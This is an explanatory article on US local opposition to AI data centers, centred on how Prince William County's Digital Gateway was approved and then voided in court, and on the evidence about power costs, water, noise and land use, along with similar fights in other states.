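# Local opposition to AI data centers in the United States, from the Prince William Digital Gateway onward

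## How the Prince William Digital Gateway was approved and then defeated

A data center is a building or campus of buildings full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The largest now train and run artificial intelligence models. Developers describe them by the electric power they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). Since about 2021, residents, preservation groups and local officials in the United States have delayed or stopped a growing number of data center projects. The best-known case is the Prince William Digital Gateway, a campus of up to 37 buildings that two developers planned beside a Civil War battlefield in Northern Virginia. The county approved it in December 2023, the courts voided the approval, and the last developer gave up in July 2026.

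Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, according to WTOP's *How Virginia became the world’s data center capital and how it’s going* (2026). The cluster grew around early internet companies such as UUNET and AOL, which moved their headquarters to Ashburn, in Loudoun County, in the late 1990s. Power there was cheap and plentiful, and AOL laid a large fiber network around its campus. Residential real estate made up 81 percent of Loudoun's economy when the housing market crashed in 2008, and the county lost a third of its tax base "almost overnight," its economic development director says in NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*. The county sought commercial taxpayers and found them in data centers, as neighboring Prince William later did.

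### The project on Pageland Lane

The project began in late 2020, when landowners and homeowners along Pageland Lane in Gainesville approached members of the county board about selling to data center developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), a summary of a retrospective in Northern Virginia Magazine. Their properties were in farming country next to Manassas National Battlefield Park. Ann Wheeler, who then chaired the Board of County Supervisors, saw a way to make the county less dependent on residential property taxes. Two developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters, took up the plan. Both had wealthy backers, Blackstone for QTS and Brookfield Asset Management for Compass, as Bloomberg Government's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) reported.

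News reports usually put the site at about 2,100 acres; The Washington Times (2026) gave 2,139. The county rezoned less land than that. In *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, the appeals opinion that decided the case, Judge Stuart Raphael (2026) lists three rezonings totaling 1,760 acres and 22.2 million square feet of floor area. Compass had the largest, with 884 acres and 11.5 million square feet. QTS had the other two, Digital Gateway North and Digital Gateway South, on either side of it.

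Power estimates for the campus conflict. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed the project, told Northern Virginia Magazine that it would have needed 3 to 6 GW and that the plans showed 14 substations. The trade outlet W.Media gave a maximum projected capacity of 5 GW in *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (2026). Both figures are projections for a campus without a detailed layout, as the developers had not submitted building footprints when the rezonings came to a vote. Spending estimates vary even more. Northern Virginia Magazine reported $5 billion to $20 billion, while the developers estimated $100 billion. Data Center Watch, which counts contested projects nationwide, lists the project at $24.7 billion.

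### The steps of approval

A developer can build a data center by right, without a vote by any elected body, where zoning allows it. The Pageland Lane properties were zoned agricultural and lay outside the district Prince William had set aside for data centers, so the developers needed the county's approval in stages.

The first step was a comprehensive plan amendment, a change to the county's long-range land-use plan that guides later decisions but does not itself permit building. The supervisors opened the process in July 2021, and the planning commission, which reviews land-use proposals before the supervisors vote on them, recommended against the change. The supervisors' hearing began at 7:30 p.m. on November 1, 2022, and lasted nearly 14 hours, with more than 240 speakers. The supervisors adopted the amendment without discussion just before 9 a.m. the next day, according to Potomac Local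 News' *Court Ruling Draws Fire from Oak Valley HOA Over Ignored Citizen Input* (2025).

The next step was rezoning, a binding vote that changes what an owner may build on a piece of land. Virginia law requires the planning commission to advertise and hold a hearing, then make a recommendation. The supervisors must then advertise and hold a second hearing before they vote. Before the vote, developers offer "proffers," written promises that become part of the zoning ordinance once the supervisors accept them. The proffers for the Gateway included caps on noise at neighboring homes.

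The Gateway failed at the rezoning stage, but even a valid rezoning would have left it needing two more approvals. County staff must approve a site plan, the engineering drawings that show where each building, road and drain will go. The State Corporation Commission, a state regulator, must approve high-voltage transmission lines in a separate proceeding.

### The 27-hour meeting

Wheeler, the project's leading supporter on the board, was about to leave office when the rezonings reached the supervisors. Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed the Gateway, had defeated her in the 2023 elections, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The newly elected board was to take over in January 2024. On November 8, 2023, the planning commission recommended that the supervisors deny all three applications. The supervisors scheduled their hearing for December 12.

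Virginia law required two newspaper advertisements before that hearing, and the first did not appear. Mac Haddow is president of the homeowners association in Oak Valley, a neighborhood of 254 homes next to the site. He says he obtained a November 30 email in which the county attorney acknowledged the error and recommended advertising again and holding a new hearing. According to Haddow, the email also described the developers as "willing to accept the risk" of a lawsuit.

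The meeting opened with a closed session about probable litigation. Supervisor Robert Weir then moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but the motion failed, five to three. Six hours of presentations followed, in which county staff recommended denial, and then more than 17 hours of public comment. In the early morning, while residents were still speaking, the developers submitted revised proffers that staff had no time to vet thoroughly. Weir's motion to deny the rezonings failed on a four-four tie. A motion to approve them passed, four to three, with one abstention. The supervisors adjourned at 1:14 p.m., 27 hours after the meeting began.

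### Two lawsuits, two judges

Opponents had 30 days to sue over the notice, and two groups did. The Oak Valley association and 11 other landowners brought one case, and 10 more landowners brought the other, known as *Burke*. Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed *Burke* on October 31, 2024. This was probably the suit that the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, had joined, since an opinion piece by the Trust mentioned an upcoming October 31 court date in its case. Hudson agreed that the advertisements had broken the timing rules. But relying only on the written record, Hudson blamed the newspaper, The Washington Post, for the missing advertisement, and Virginia law excuses a county when the newspaper is at fault.

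Judge Kimberly Irving, of the same circuit court, thought the written record was not enough to determine who was to blame, and held a five-day trial in the Oak Valley case in June 2025. In August, based on the trial evidence, Irving voided all three rezonings and found that the defects in the notice were "solely caused by the County," as quoted in WTOP's *Judge voids Digital Gateway rezoning in Prince William County*. The supervisors and both developers appealed.

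### What the Court of Appeals decided

Raphael's opinion of March 31, 2026, for a three-judge panel, first considers standing, which is whether these plaintiffs had a right to sue. In Virginia, a challenger must own or occupy property close to the land in question and must face a particular harm that the general public does not share. Irving had treated the Gateway as a single area, so that anyone near one edge could challenge all of it. Raphael called this an error because the county had passed three independent ordinances, and he looked for a qualified plaintiff near the land each one covered.

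Standing was easy to establish for Compass, which had seven nearby plaintiffs, one of them 130 feet from the boundary. Digital Gateway South had only Stephanie Chartrand, who lived 986 feet away. Digital Gateway North had Jose Medina, roughly 1,300 feet away, who had bought land to raise polo horses and feared that noise would disturb them. The developers answered that their proffers capped noise at 60 decibels by day and 55 by night. But their own presentation to the supervisors undermined that answer, because it listed woodland at about 15 decibels and conversation at about 60.

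Once standing was settled, the case depended on when the county had advertised the hearing. The county had planned to advertise on November 28 and December 5. On November 20 its clerk emailed the Post, which quoted a price of $7,509.48 and asked for confirmation by three o'clock the next day. The clerk never replied. When the first advertisement did not run, the county kept the hearing date and bought space on December 2, 5 and 9. The state rules and county ordinance then in force compare with those dates as follows.

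| Rule | Set by | What the county did |
|---|---|---|
| First advertisement no more than 14 days before the vote | State | Complied: it ran 10 days before the hearing |
| At least six days between the first and second advertisements | State and county | Left three days, December 2 to December 5 |
| Advertisement names a place where people can read the proposal | State and county | Named the clerk's office, which had no text until December 7 |
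| Hearing at least five days after the second advertisement | County | Left seven days if December 5 counts as the second, three if December 9 does |

The county and the developers argued that the December 9 advertisement should count as the second, which would fix the problem with the six-day gap. Raphael saw some logic in this, but counting it that way broke the five-day rule instead. The state had dropped that rule earlier in 2023, but the county had not yet removed it from its ordinance.

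The unavailable documents were a more serious failing than the timing of the advertisements. A resident named Kara Klaas took the newspaper advertisement to the clerk's office on December 4 and asked to see the documents it described. The clerks told her they would not be available until December 7. The county argued that an advertisement may tell people where a proposal will eventually be available. Raphael answered that people must be able to read the proposal when the advertisement runs. The distinction matters for other counties because Virginia has since relaxed the timing rules. *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), a guide to the ruling by the law firm Williams Mullen, notes that a 2025 amendment removed the six-day gap. Under the newer schedule, the December 2 and December 5 advertisements would probably have been on time, but the documents would still have been unavailable when the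 advertisements ran.

Two possible excuses for the poor notice remained. State law protects a county that submits a "correct and timely" request which the newspaper then fails to publish, but Raphael read this to require some fault by the newspaper, and accepted Irving's finding that there was none. The statute also says that a person with actual notice gives up the right to object, and several plaintiffs knew about the hearing, including Haddow and Chartrand, who had spoken at it. Raphael held that this waiver covers only the individual letters that a county must send to affected and adjoining owners, because newspaper advertisements protect the public at large and one resident's knowledge cannot make up for a failure to tell everyone else. Chartrand was the only plaintiff near Digital Gateway South, so a broader waiver would have left that rezoning standing.

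The rezonings were therefore void ab initio, or legally invalid from the start. A Virginia county has no inherent power to rezone. It can do so only by following the steps the legislature set, so a vote taken without them has no legal force. Raphael conceded that the rule is harsh, since missing a deadline by one day can undo months of work, but noted that the legislature had chosen exact requirements here and looser ones elsewhere. The court took no position on the merits of data centers.

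The 2022 plan amendment survived because the residents had challenged it on grounds other than a missed advertisement. In their earlier suit, they argued that the supervisors had broken a duty to "listen to and consider" what speakers told them at the 14-hour overnight hearing. On July 22, 2025, the Court of Appeals agreed that the residents had standing but found no such duty in the statutes, according to the Bond Case Briefs digest *Oak Valley Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Prince William County Board of Supervisors* (2025). Virginia's Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

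### Why nobody voted again

After the March ruling, the supervisors voted unanimously on April 14 not to take the case to the state Supreme Court, according to Boleman's *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio* (2026). Compass withdrew the same month. QTS continued alone until July 2, when it dropped its petition and announced that it was terminating the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

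Bloomberg Government fairly described the reason the developers lost their zoning as a "clerical error," but that error does not fully explain why they lost the project. A void vote leaves the application open, and the plan amendment still favored data centers on the site, so a willing board could have advertised properly and voted again. Counsel for the developers told the appeals judges that a one-year deadline had ruled out any postponement in December 2023, but Raphael found that the developers' revisions to their applications had restarted the one-year period.

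The developers seem to have lacked a willing board. In a footnote, Raphael doubted that a later vote would have succeeded, since Wheeler had cast the deciding vote and was about to leave. At least one supervisor suggested during the meeting that colleagues were rushing so that Wheeler could take part. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation told Northern Virginia Magazine that voters had removed the members who supported the project and that public opposition was "ultimately what killed the project itself." This probably overstates the turnover, since Wheeler is the only departing supporter whom Raphael names. But if the other votes stayed the same, replacing her with an opponent was enough to turn a four-to-three vote in favor into four to three against.

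The political explanation does not easily account for the board's conduct in court. The board that took office in 2024 kept defending the rezonings, and appealed when Irving struck them down. It may have had reasons other than support for the project. A strict reading of the notice law exposes other rezonings to challenge, and a county that abandons its own ordinance may worry about claims from developers. The supervisor for the Occoquan District, in a *Statement on Judge Irving's Ruling*, described the county attorney's first motions after the decision as routine. Still, the appeal shows that the 2023 election did not by itself produce a board ready to drop the case. The board did not do so until April 2026, after a second loss in court.

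The best evidence of how a fresh vote would have gone came on July 7, 2026, five days after QTS quit. The supervisors were considering the Dulles South Innovation Center, a data center complex proposed for 1,940 acres of homes and small farms just north of the Gateway site. *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that more than 100 people on both sides spoke in a five-hour meeting, and that the supervisors then refused the change the project needed. Unlike the Gateway's defeat, this one did not involve a notice error. *Doomed from the start* (Lifton, 2026), an article from the vendor GatherGov, records the refusal as unanimous.

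Dulles South is an imperfect comparison for the Gateway. By Lifton's account it was twice as dense, which may have lost it votes that the Gateway would have kept, and the supervisors who rejected it had just seen a rezoning fail after years of litigation. Their vote is therefore better evidence about the board in the summer of 2026 than in January 2024. But replacing only the chair would have turned a narrow approval into a narrow refusal, and the board rejected Dulles South by a wide margin. Opposition had spread well beyond the seat that Wheeler lost, in a county where, as Wittenberg notes, officials had seldom turned a data center down. The developers' conduct is consistent with this, since Compass gave up when the county did and QTS spent its last months on the project asking a court to restore the 2023 vote.

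## What residents object to, what supporters answer, and what the evidence shows

The people who spoke through the night at the Gateway hearings came to talk about power lines, water, noise and the battlefield, although a missing newspaper advertisement decided the case in court. Elena Schlossberg formally founded their best-known group, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, in 2014, according to Planet Forward's *Virginia groups oppose proposed mega-data center*. The Coalition became known for opposing a 230-kilovolt line that Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, applied to build the next year to supply Amazon. Schlossberg now says data centers harm affordable electricity as well as "the integrity of our water and our air and our communities," according to Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data Center Development Nationwide*.

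The Piedmont Environmental Council focuses on cost, arguing before state regulators that other customers appear to be subsidizing the grid equipment data centers need. Preservation groups also opposed the Gateway. In a letter dated the day before the supervisors' December 2023 hearing, the Coalition to Protect America's National Parks (2023) objected to new transmission lines, higher utility rates, and harm to the battlefield and a neighboring state forest. It added that the developers had offered fewer parks and wildlife corridors than the county's plan called for.

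Landowners supported the Gateway because they wanted to sell their land and developers wanted to buy it. Ann Wheeler, the former board chair, accused opponents of spreading "misinformation" and pointed to union jobs and tax revenue for social services. She told Inside Climate News that data centers will be built somewhere, and said, "I would rather have that tax revenue in Virginia." Josh Levi of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said companies build where local zoning permits, but the Gateway needed a rezoning.

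The fullest test of these claims is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). The Data Center Coalition welcomed the study as a "fact-based assessment," but its findings also support several of the residents' complaints. Regulators and auditors have since updated some of this evidence, mostly on power costs.

### Tax revenue, tax exemptions and jobs

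Wheeler said the county expected about $65 million from data centers in fiscal 2020 and about $550 million in fiscal 2027, according to All Virginia News. Prince William County's *Proposed FY2027 Budget Top Ten Questions* (2026) supports the second figure, listing $549.7 million, or about 28 percent of general revenue. The first is less certain because Potomac Local reports about $52 million for fiscal 2020. Either figure implies more than eightfold growth over seven years.

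The final total for 2027 is probably higher. The supervisors raised the tax on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100 of value, which adds $21 million according to the Occoquan District's *The FY27 Budget Falls Short*. They also set the real estate tax rate at 86.5 cents per $100, as InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors vote to restore full funding to county schools* (2026) reported. The average homeowner saves roughly $240 a year compared with the proposed rate of 90.6 cents. Schools receive 57 percent of general revenue.

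County finance officials expected the Gateway to bring in $400.5 million a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Massive Virginia data center development drives debate about price of technological advancement*. That is almost three-quarters of what the county now expects from all its data centers. The county gave up a large sum, though the forecast was for a campus that might have taken many years to fill.

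Virginia as a whole gets a worse bargain from data centers than its counties do. The counties collect property tax from data centers, while most of the sales tax that data centers are excused from would have gone to the state. The sales tax exemption, which covers servers and other equipment, saved the industry $928 million in fiscal 2023. JLARC estimated that the state recovers 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it spends on the exemption, compared with 41 cents for its average business incentive. The annual cost has since grown to $1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026), or nearly $2 billion, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. In 2026 lawmakers kept the exemption but agreed on a temporary tax on data centers' power use, worth about $600 million a year.

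Jobs are the weakest part of the supporters' case, at least after construction ends. A typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. That is one worker for every 5,000 square feet, while some distribution centers employ one for every 650 square feet. At the data center ratio, the Gateway's 22.2 million square feet would have employed about 4,400 people. Construction employs far more people per building, with about 1,500 on site at the peak of a 12- to 18-month job. JLARC credited the industry with 74,000 Virginia jobs a year, counting suppliers and the businesses where workers spend their pay, but 59,000 of those came from construction and will last only if companies keep building.

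### Power bills

Power plants and high-voltage lines cost nearly the same to own whether customers use them heavily or lightly. A utility divides these fixed costs among groups of customers, called rate classes, largely according to how much power each group uses. A new data center therefore pays part of the existing costs, but it may also require new plants and lines.

An invented example shows how the two effects can offset each other. Suppose customers using 1,000 MW pay $200 million a year in fixed costs, or $200,000 per MW, and a 500 MW data center joins the system. Whether the average rises or falls depends on the cost of the new equipment the data center needs.

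| Yearly cost added | Average cost per MW with the data center | Average cost per MW if it is never built |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $160,000 (down 20%) | $240,000 (up 20%) |
| $100 million | $200,000 (unchanged) | $300,000 (up 50%) |
| $160 million | $240,000 (up 20%) | $360,000 (up 80%) |

The last column assumes that the utility has already spent the money and may recover it from the customers who remain. A separate rate class can change both outcomes. The utility could charge the data center the whole $160 million and leave everyone else at $200,000 per MW. It could also require a minimum payment even if the center pulls out. If that minimum were 85 percent of a $100 million cost, other customers would cover the remaining $15 million, and their costs would rise 7.5 percent instead of 50 percent.

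JLARC found that data centers were paying their full cost of service in 2024. Its consultant independently divided Dominion's costs among rate classes and got nearly the same shares as the utility. But JLARC expected future growth to raise everyone's costs, because Virginia would need many new power plants and lines and because scarce power costs more. By 2040, a typical household would pay an extra $14 to $37 a month in 2024 dollars, on top of about $90 for generation and transmission. The low figure applies if the state builds enough to meet only half the expected demand.

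Later data give less support to the finding about current costs. The consultant had tested a class that combined most data centers with other large businesses. In a later rate case, the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025) looked separately at the largest, steadiest users, which are mainly data centers. In 2024 Dominion earned a return of 6.28 percent on serving them, the lowest for any class except outdoor lighting, and 20.75 percent on serving the other large customers. On transmission alone, the returns were 3.01 and 22.41 percent. The largest users still covered their costs and left some profit, so the low return does not prove that households paid data centers' bills. But these users contributed much less to profit than the other large customers did, a difference that an average over the combined class would hide.

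Data centers also affect electricity bills through the regional market run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM pays power plants to be available in future years, at a price set by auction. That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in mid-2024 to $325 for the year starting in mid-2028, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and would have risen further without temporary price caps. PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions.

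Much of that money is for data centers that may never open. Expected growth in data center demand added $21.3 billion to capacity costs over three of those auctions, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. Existing and expected data centers together added $23.1 billion in the same auctions, according to the monitor's report, Monitoring Analytics (2026). PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so customers can start paying for a data center before it is finished, or even if the developer abandons it.

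These billions do not pass directly into household bills. Power Magazine noted that utilities that own plants or have private contracts do not pay the auction price for that supply. PJM (2026) points out that capacity is only part of wholesale cost, which is only part of a retail bill. The effect is still large and spreads across the region, so a county that rejects a data center does little to protect its residents if the developer builds elsewhere in PJM. JLARC also recognized this limit.

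Virginia's regulators have created a new Dominion rate class, GS-5, for customers that need at least 25 MW and use it steadily. It takes effect in January 2027. New customers in the class must sign 14-year contracts and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per MW. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity, and they owe an exit fee if they leave early. In July 2026, the regulators also ordered Dominion to make data centers pay up front for some of the substations and lines that connect them to the grid. The same order changed how Dominion divides transmission costs. This cut a planned increase for the typical household from $2.90 a month to $0.94, Utility Dive reported.

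Chris Miller of the Piedmont Environmental Council called the July order "an important first step" but said it did not settle who pays for regional lines and new gas plants (Aton, 2026, *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*). The Data Center Coalition replied that the industry is committed to paying its full cost and that households' share of transmission costs is already falling. Both can be right, because households can pay a smaller share of a much larger total. No Virginia rate class can shield households from higher prices in the PJM market. Bowring wants PJM to buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction, and says that otherwise technology companies cannot keep their March 2026 White House pledge to protect consumers from price rises.

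### Water

Wheeler answered the objection about water by saying that the Gateway's buildings would have been air-cooled and would not have needed much. A data center's water use does depend mostly on its type of cooling. Evaporative systems carry heat away by turning water into vapor, so operators must keep refilling them. Other systems recirculate their water or use none. But dry cooling generally takes more electricity, so a design that saves water can strengthen the objection about power.

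Most Virginia data center buildings use no more water than a large office building, which averages 6.7 million gallons a year. But in 2023, 11 buildings each used over 50 million gallons, and one used 243 million. The industry used 2.1 billion gallons, more than a third of it reclaimed wastewater, and accounted for less than half a percent of water withdrawals in the state. At the six water utilities JLARC examined, its share of supply ranged from 0.2 to 21 percent.

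A data center that uses a small share of a town's water over a year can still strain the system in summer. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when households are also watering their lawns, and a utility must size its pipes and treatment plants for that peak demand. A hypothetical building that used 50 million gallons a year would average 137,000 gallons a day, but if it used half of its annual total in the 90 hottest days, it would need about 278,000 gallons a day during that period.

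JLARC judged current water use sustainable because the state limits withdrawals from rivers and aquifers. It was less satisfied with how localities decide who gets the available water. Some local officials did not know whether they could legally ask a developer for an estimate of water use, and developers were often reluctant to give one. Residents who say nobody has told them how much water a project will use may therefore be right, even if the amount turns out to be small.

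### Noise

Data centers' cooling equipment hums all day and night, while their backup diesel generators are loud but seldom run. Operators typically test each generator for 10 to 30 minutes a month and for one to four hours once a year. Most operators reported no more than two minor outages per site in two years.

The hum causes most of the lasting disputes. Katherine Kulick of the HOA Roundtable of Northern Virginia, a homeowners' group, said in Fox 5 DC's *'No to data centers'* that the fans "sound like jet engines." JLARC's measurements do not support that comparison. It recorded 40 to 59 decibels at sites where neighbors had complained, typically below the 55- or 60-decibel limits that Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties set for residential areas.

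Yet the limits are a poor test of this noise. Localities usually measure in A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low frequencies, and they wrote their rules for parties and barking dogs. A constant low hum can comply with the law and still keep someone awake. Neighbors told JLARC's staff about migraines, lost sleep and decks they no longer used. Those interviews show that some people suffer, but they don't establish how common the symptoms are or whether the noise caused them. Most data centers draw no complaints. The study counted at least 15 sites that had drawn them, about 10 percent of the total.

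The Gateway's developers promised to cap noise at 60 and 55 decibels, but those caps would have allowed most of the levels that had already brought complaints elsewhere. Quieting a data center after it opens is slow. Residents of Great Oak, a Prince William neighborhood, complained to the police in May 2022, and some were still dissatisfied in October 2024, although the noise had fallen. JLARC recommended modeling sound before construction and setting limits that better capture low frequencies. The governor vetoed a 2025 bill that would have made localities require noise studies for sites near homes and schools.

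The generators matter more for air quality. They produce less than 4 percent of Northern Virginia's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. But during a long regional blackout, their permits would let them emit about half as much as all sources in the region emit in a normal year. Regional monitors cannot measure the air that people next to a large cluster breathe, so in 2024 the state began a three-year study of it.

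### Land, power lines and house prices

The objection to building near the Manassas battlefield rests partly on official maps. David Duncan, president of the American Battlefield Trust, told Northern Virginia Magazine that some of the Gateway site was on land the National Park Service defines as core battlefield. Buildings there would have stood 50 to 100 feet tall. Preservation experts told JLARC that data centers threaten historic sites in much the same way as warehouses and shopping centers. That is a fair answer to the claim that data centers are uniquely harmful, but it doesn't address the objection at Manassas, which would apply equally to a warehouse of the same size. The law offers limited protection because private developers generally have to study their projects' effects on historic sites only when they need a federal permit, for example to disturb a wetland, or when local rules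 require it.

The farmland figures depend heavily on the area measured. The data centers operating in Virginia in 2024 occupied land equal to 1.4 percent of the farmland the state lost between 2017 and 2022, and conservation experts saw solar farms as the larger threat. But in Loudoun and Prince William counties, data centers accounted for 20 to 30 percent of land development from 2013 to 2021. Both counties were growing fast, so builders might have put houses or warehouses on some of that land anyway.

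Transmission lines draw people who live far from any data center into the dispute. In WTOP's *Data center concerns flare at Prince William County town hall* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, who represents part of the county in Congress, complained that the lines "go through the communities, homes and schools and parks" and that residents then pay for them. JLARC's modeling supports the first point. To meet the expected demand, Virginia would have to increase the capacity of lines into Dominion's region by about 40 percent by 2040 and build more lines within the region, often through densely populated areas.

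JLARC found no evidence that data centers hurt house prices, though its method could have missed some harm. Its staff interviewed neighborhood representatives, county assessors and a real estate agents' association, and almost none had seen prices fall or sales slow near data centers. Many attributed this to Northern Virginia's housing shortage, which makes buyers less choosy. In a rising market, a house beside a data center could gain value, but less than a similar house a mile away. Interviews would probably not reveal that difference, and finding it would require comparing sale prices. The question affects a growing number of people, and 29 percent of data center properties were within 200 feet of land zoned for homes.

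### Which objections hold up

Of the residents' objections, the one about power costs is generally the best supported by evidence. Data centers have raised prices in the PJM market, and their growth will require power plants and transmission lines that Virginia would not otherwise build. How much of the cost households pay depends on regulators, and a county board has almost no say in it. Residents are also generally right that data centers create few permanent jobs for their size, although the centers pay a lot of local tax relative to the number of people they employ.

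The harm from water use and noise depends on the site. A dry-cooled building half a mile from the nearest house may bother nobody, while an evaporatively cooled one on a small water system, or a row of fans behind a bedroom, can do real harm. A board can prevent much of this through distance, design and enforceable limits. Those steps would not satisfy people who want Pageland Lane to stay farmland or who think no large building belongs beside a battlefield. Better measurements would not change their minds, or the minds of neighbors who would rather have the $400 million a year.

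## How the fights in Arizona, Georgia and other states were decided

In Prince William County, opponents won an election and a lawsuit before the last developer gave up. Elsewhere, they have often won without either, because a council refused the project or the developer withdrew before a vote. Where officials backed a project, residents have sued or tried to vote them out. In 2026, residents also turned to ballot measures, which can restrict every data center in a town.

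### Refusals and withdrawals

The most expensive of the early projects to be withdrawn was in Arizona, where the developer Tract proposed a $14 billion campus in Goodyear and Buckeye, west of Phoenix. The project needed a rezoning. Residents objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources, and Tract withdrew in May 2024, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. That August, Tract announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, having first talked to the authorities and won the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the two as separate projects and counts the original as blocked, though Tract may only have moved it.

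Tucson's refusal of Project Blue did not stop the project either. Beale Infrastructure planned a $3.6 billion campus on 290 acres outside the city limits. *ZONING*, from the trade outlet New Project Media, linked the campus to Amazon's cloud business. Pima County amended its comprehensive plan, rezoned the land and agreed in June 2025 to sell it to Beale for $21 million. The sale depended on Tucson annexing the site, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*. Annexation would have given the campus city water.

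Opponents objected to the water use and secrecy and doubted that the city would gain much. Beale promised to run the campus on reclaimed water and to replace what it consumed. It also promised 180 permanent jobs and 3,000 construction jobs, according to Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025). The mayor and council voted unanimously on August 6, 2025, to end negotiations. Councilwoman Nikki Lee had warned the day before that doing so "removes us from the process entirely and places that responsibility elsewhere."

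Lee was right about the process. Beale continued through the county and the electric utility, and the campus is now under construction. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that the company says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028. Instead of city water, the site has its own wells, with state permits to pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year. New Project Media put the original plan's needs at 0.78 million gallons a day, or about 285 million a year. Unless Beale finds another supply, the campus will have to run on roughly a ninth of that. The plan Tucson rejected, however, relied mostly on reclaimed wastewater rather than groundwater.

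Opponents have since pressured the builders' suppliers. In July 2026 a Tucson recycling business stopped providing water to the construction crews after a public backlash, according to *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026). Elsewhere in Arizona, the Phoenix suburb of Chandler refused a data center in December 2025. SpaceX has proposed a $50 billion data center near Willcox, in Cochise County. Opponents there want enforceable commitments to renewable power and a delay in permitting, according to *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says* (Davis).

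Peculiar, Missouri, changed its rules to stop a single project, a $1.5 billion technology park proposed by Diode Ventures. A group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar objected to the park's appearance, noise and effect on property values. In October 2024 the city moved to strike data centers from its zoning ordinance. That left Diode with no rezoning to apply for, whereas Tract and Beale could each look for another way to build.

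### Replacing the officials

In Cascade Locks, Oregon, the port authority supported a $100 million data center from Roundhouse Digital Infrastructure. Residents feared higher utility rates and doubted the developer's credibility. In June 2023 they recalled two port officials, and the new board canceled the project the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member who had supported Amazon's proposed data center, leaving a council made up entirely of opponents. Data Center Watch wrote in March 2025 that the council had a mandate to block the project, but did not say it had done so.

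An election is less decisive once a company has approval. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project in December 2023, just before a new board took office. The new supervisors voted to renegotiate the agreement and then to reconsider the rezoning of more than 500 acres, but a year later the two sides were still arguing over whether the county could back out. Residents elsewhere have sought to remove officials before the next scheduled election. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by September 2026, officials in more than a dozen cities and towns faced recall votes over data centers they had approved.

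In Georgia, some counties have adopted moratoria, or temporary halts on applications, but the largest political change came at the state's Public Service Commission. Its five elected members regulate what the state's main electric utility may build and charge. Republicans had controlled the commission for about thirty years. Democrats took two seats in special elections in 2025, after campaigns in which data centers' effect on bills became a contentious issue, and a third in November 2026, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). That gave them a majority, which they can use to shift costs onto data centers. They can't keep a data center off a particular piece of land, because the commission has no say over zoning. Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause data center construction across the state.

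### Stopping construction in court

The Gateway's developers lost their zoning before they had built anything, but in Botetourt County, in western Virginia, a judge stopped a $3 billion Google campus after construction had started. On June 24, 2025, the county's supervisors met in closed session for more than an hour, then voted 5–0 without discussion to approve a performance agreement with Google. The agreement, a contract setting out what the company and the county owe each other, was not on the published agenda.

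Robert Dallas, a local landowner, sued Botetourt County over how it had made the deal (Adams, *Botetourt County landowner sues county over how it made its deal*, 2026). On November 23, 2026, Judge Michael Doucette ruled that the supervisors had broken Virginia's open-government law by agreeing on the resolution "in a closed meeting" (All Virginia News, *Botetourt board closed session on Greenfield land, secret businesses before deal vote*, 2026). He voided the approval, halted construction and ordered a new public hearing. The county had called its violations technical, and Doucette answered that the law does not excuse them on that ground (Lutz, *Google paused data centers in Belgium and Virginia in the same week*, 2026). Megan Rhyne of the Virginia Coalition for Open Government told Virginia Business that such rulings are uncommon.

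Both Virginia courts refused to overlook a procedural mistake, but Google may recover more easily than the Gateway's developers did. Botetourt's supervisors backed Google unanimously in 2025. If they still do, they can hold the hearing and approve the agreement again, and Google will keep the site after a delay of months. The ruling gives residents a chance to question the deal in public, including its grid upgrades. The upgrades will cost an estimated $264 million, and Appalachian Power says its other customers will not pay for them, according to Busse (2026), in *New details emerge about Botetourt grid upgrades for Google data center*.

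In Minnesota, a county judge also issued a temporary restraining order halting Google's $1 billion data center, planned for 485 acres in Pine Island, before construction was due to begin in July 2026. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy had argued that the project's environmental review was inadequate. The developer, Ryan Companies, estimated that delays could cost it $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. That is about half a percent of the project's value, so the order will probably affect Google's schedule more than its budget.

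### From single projects to general rules

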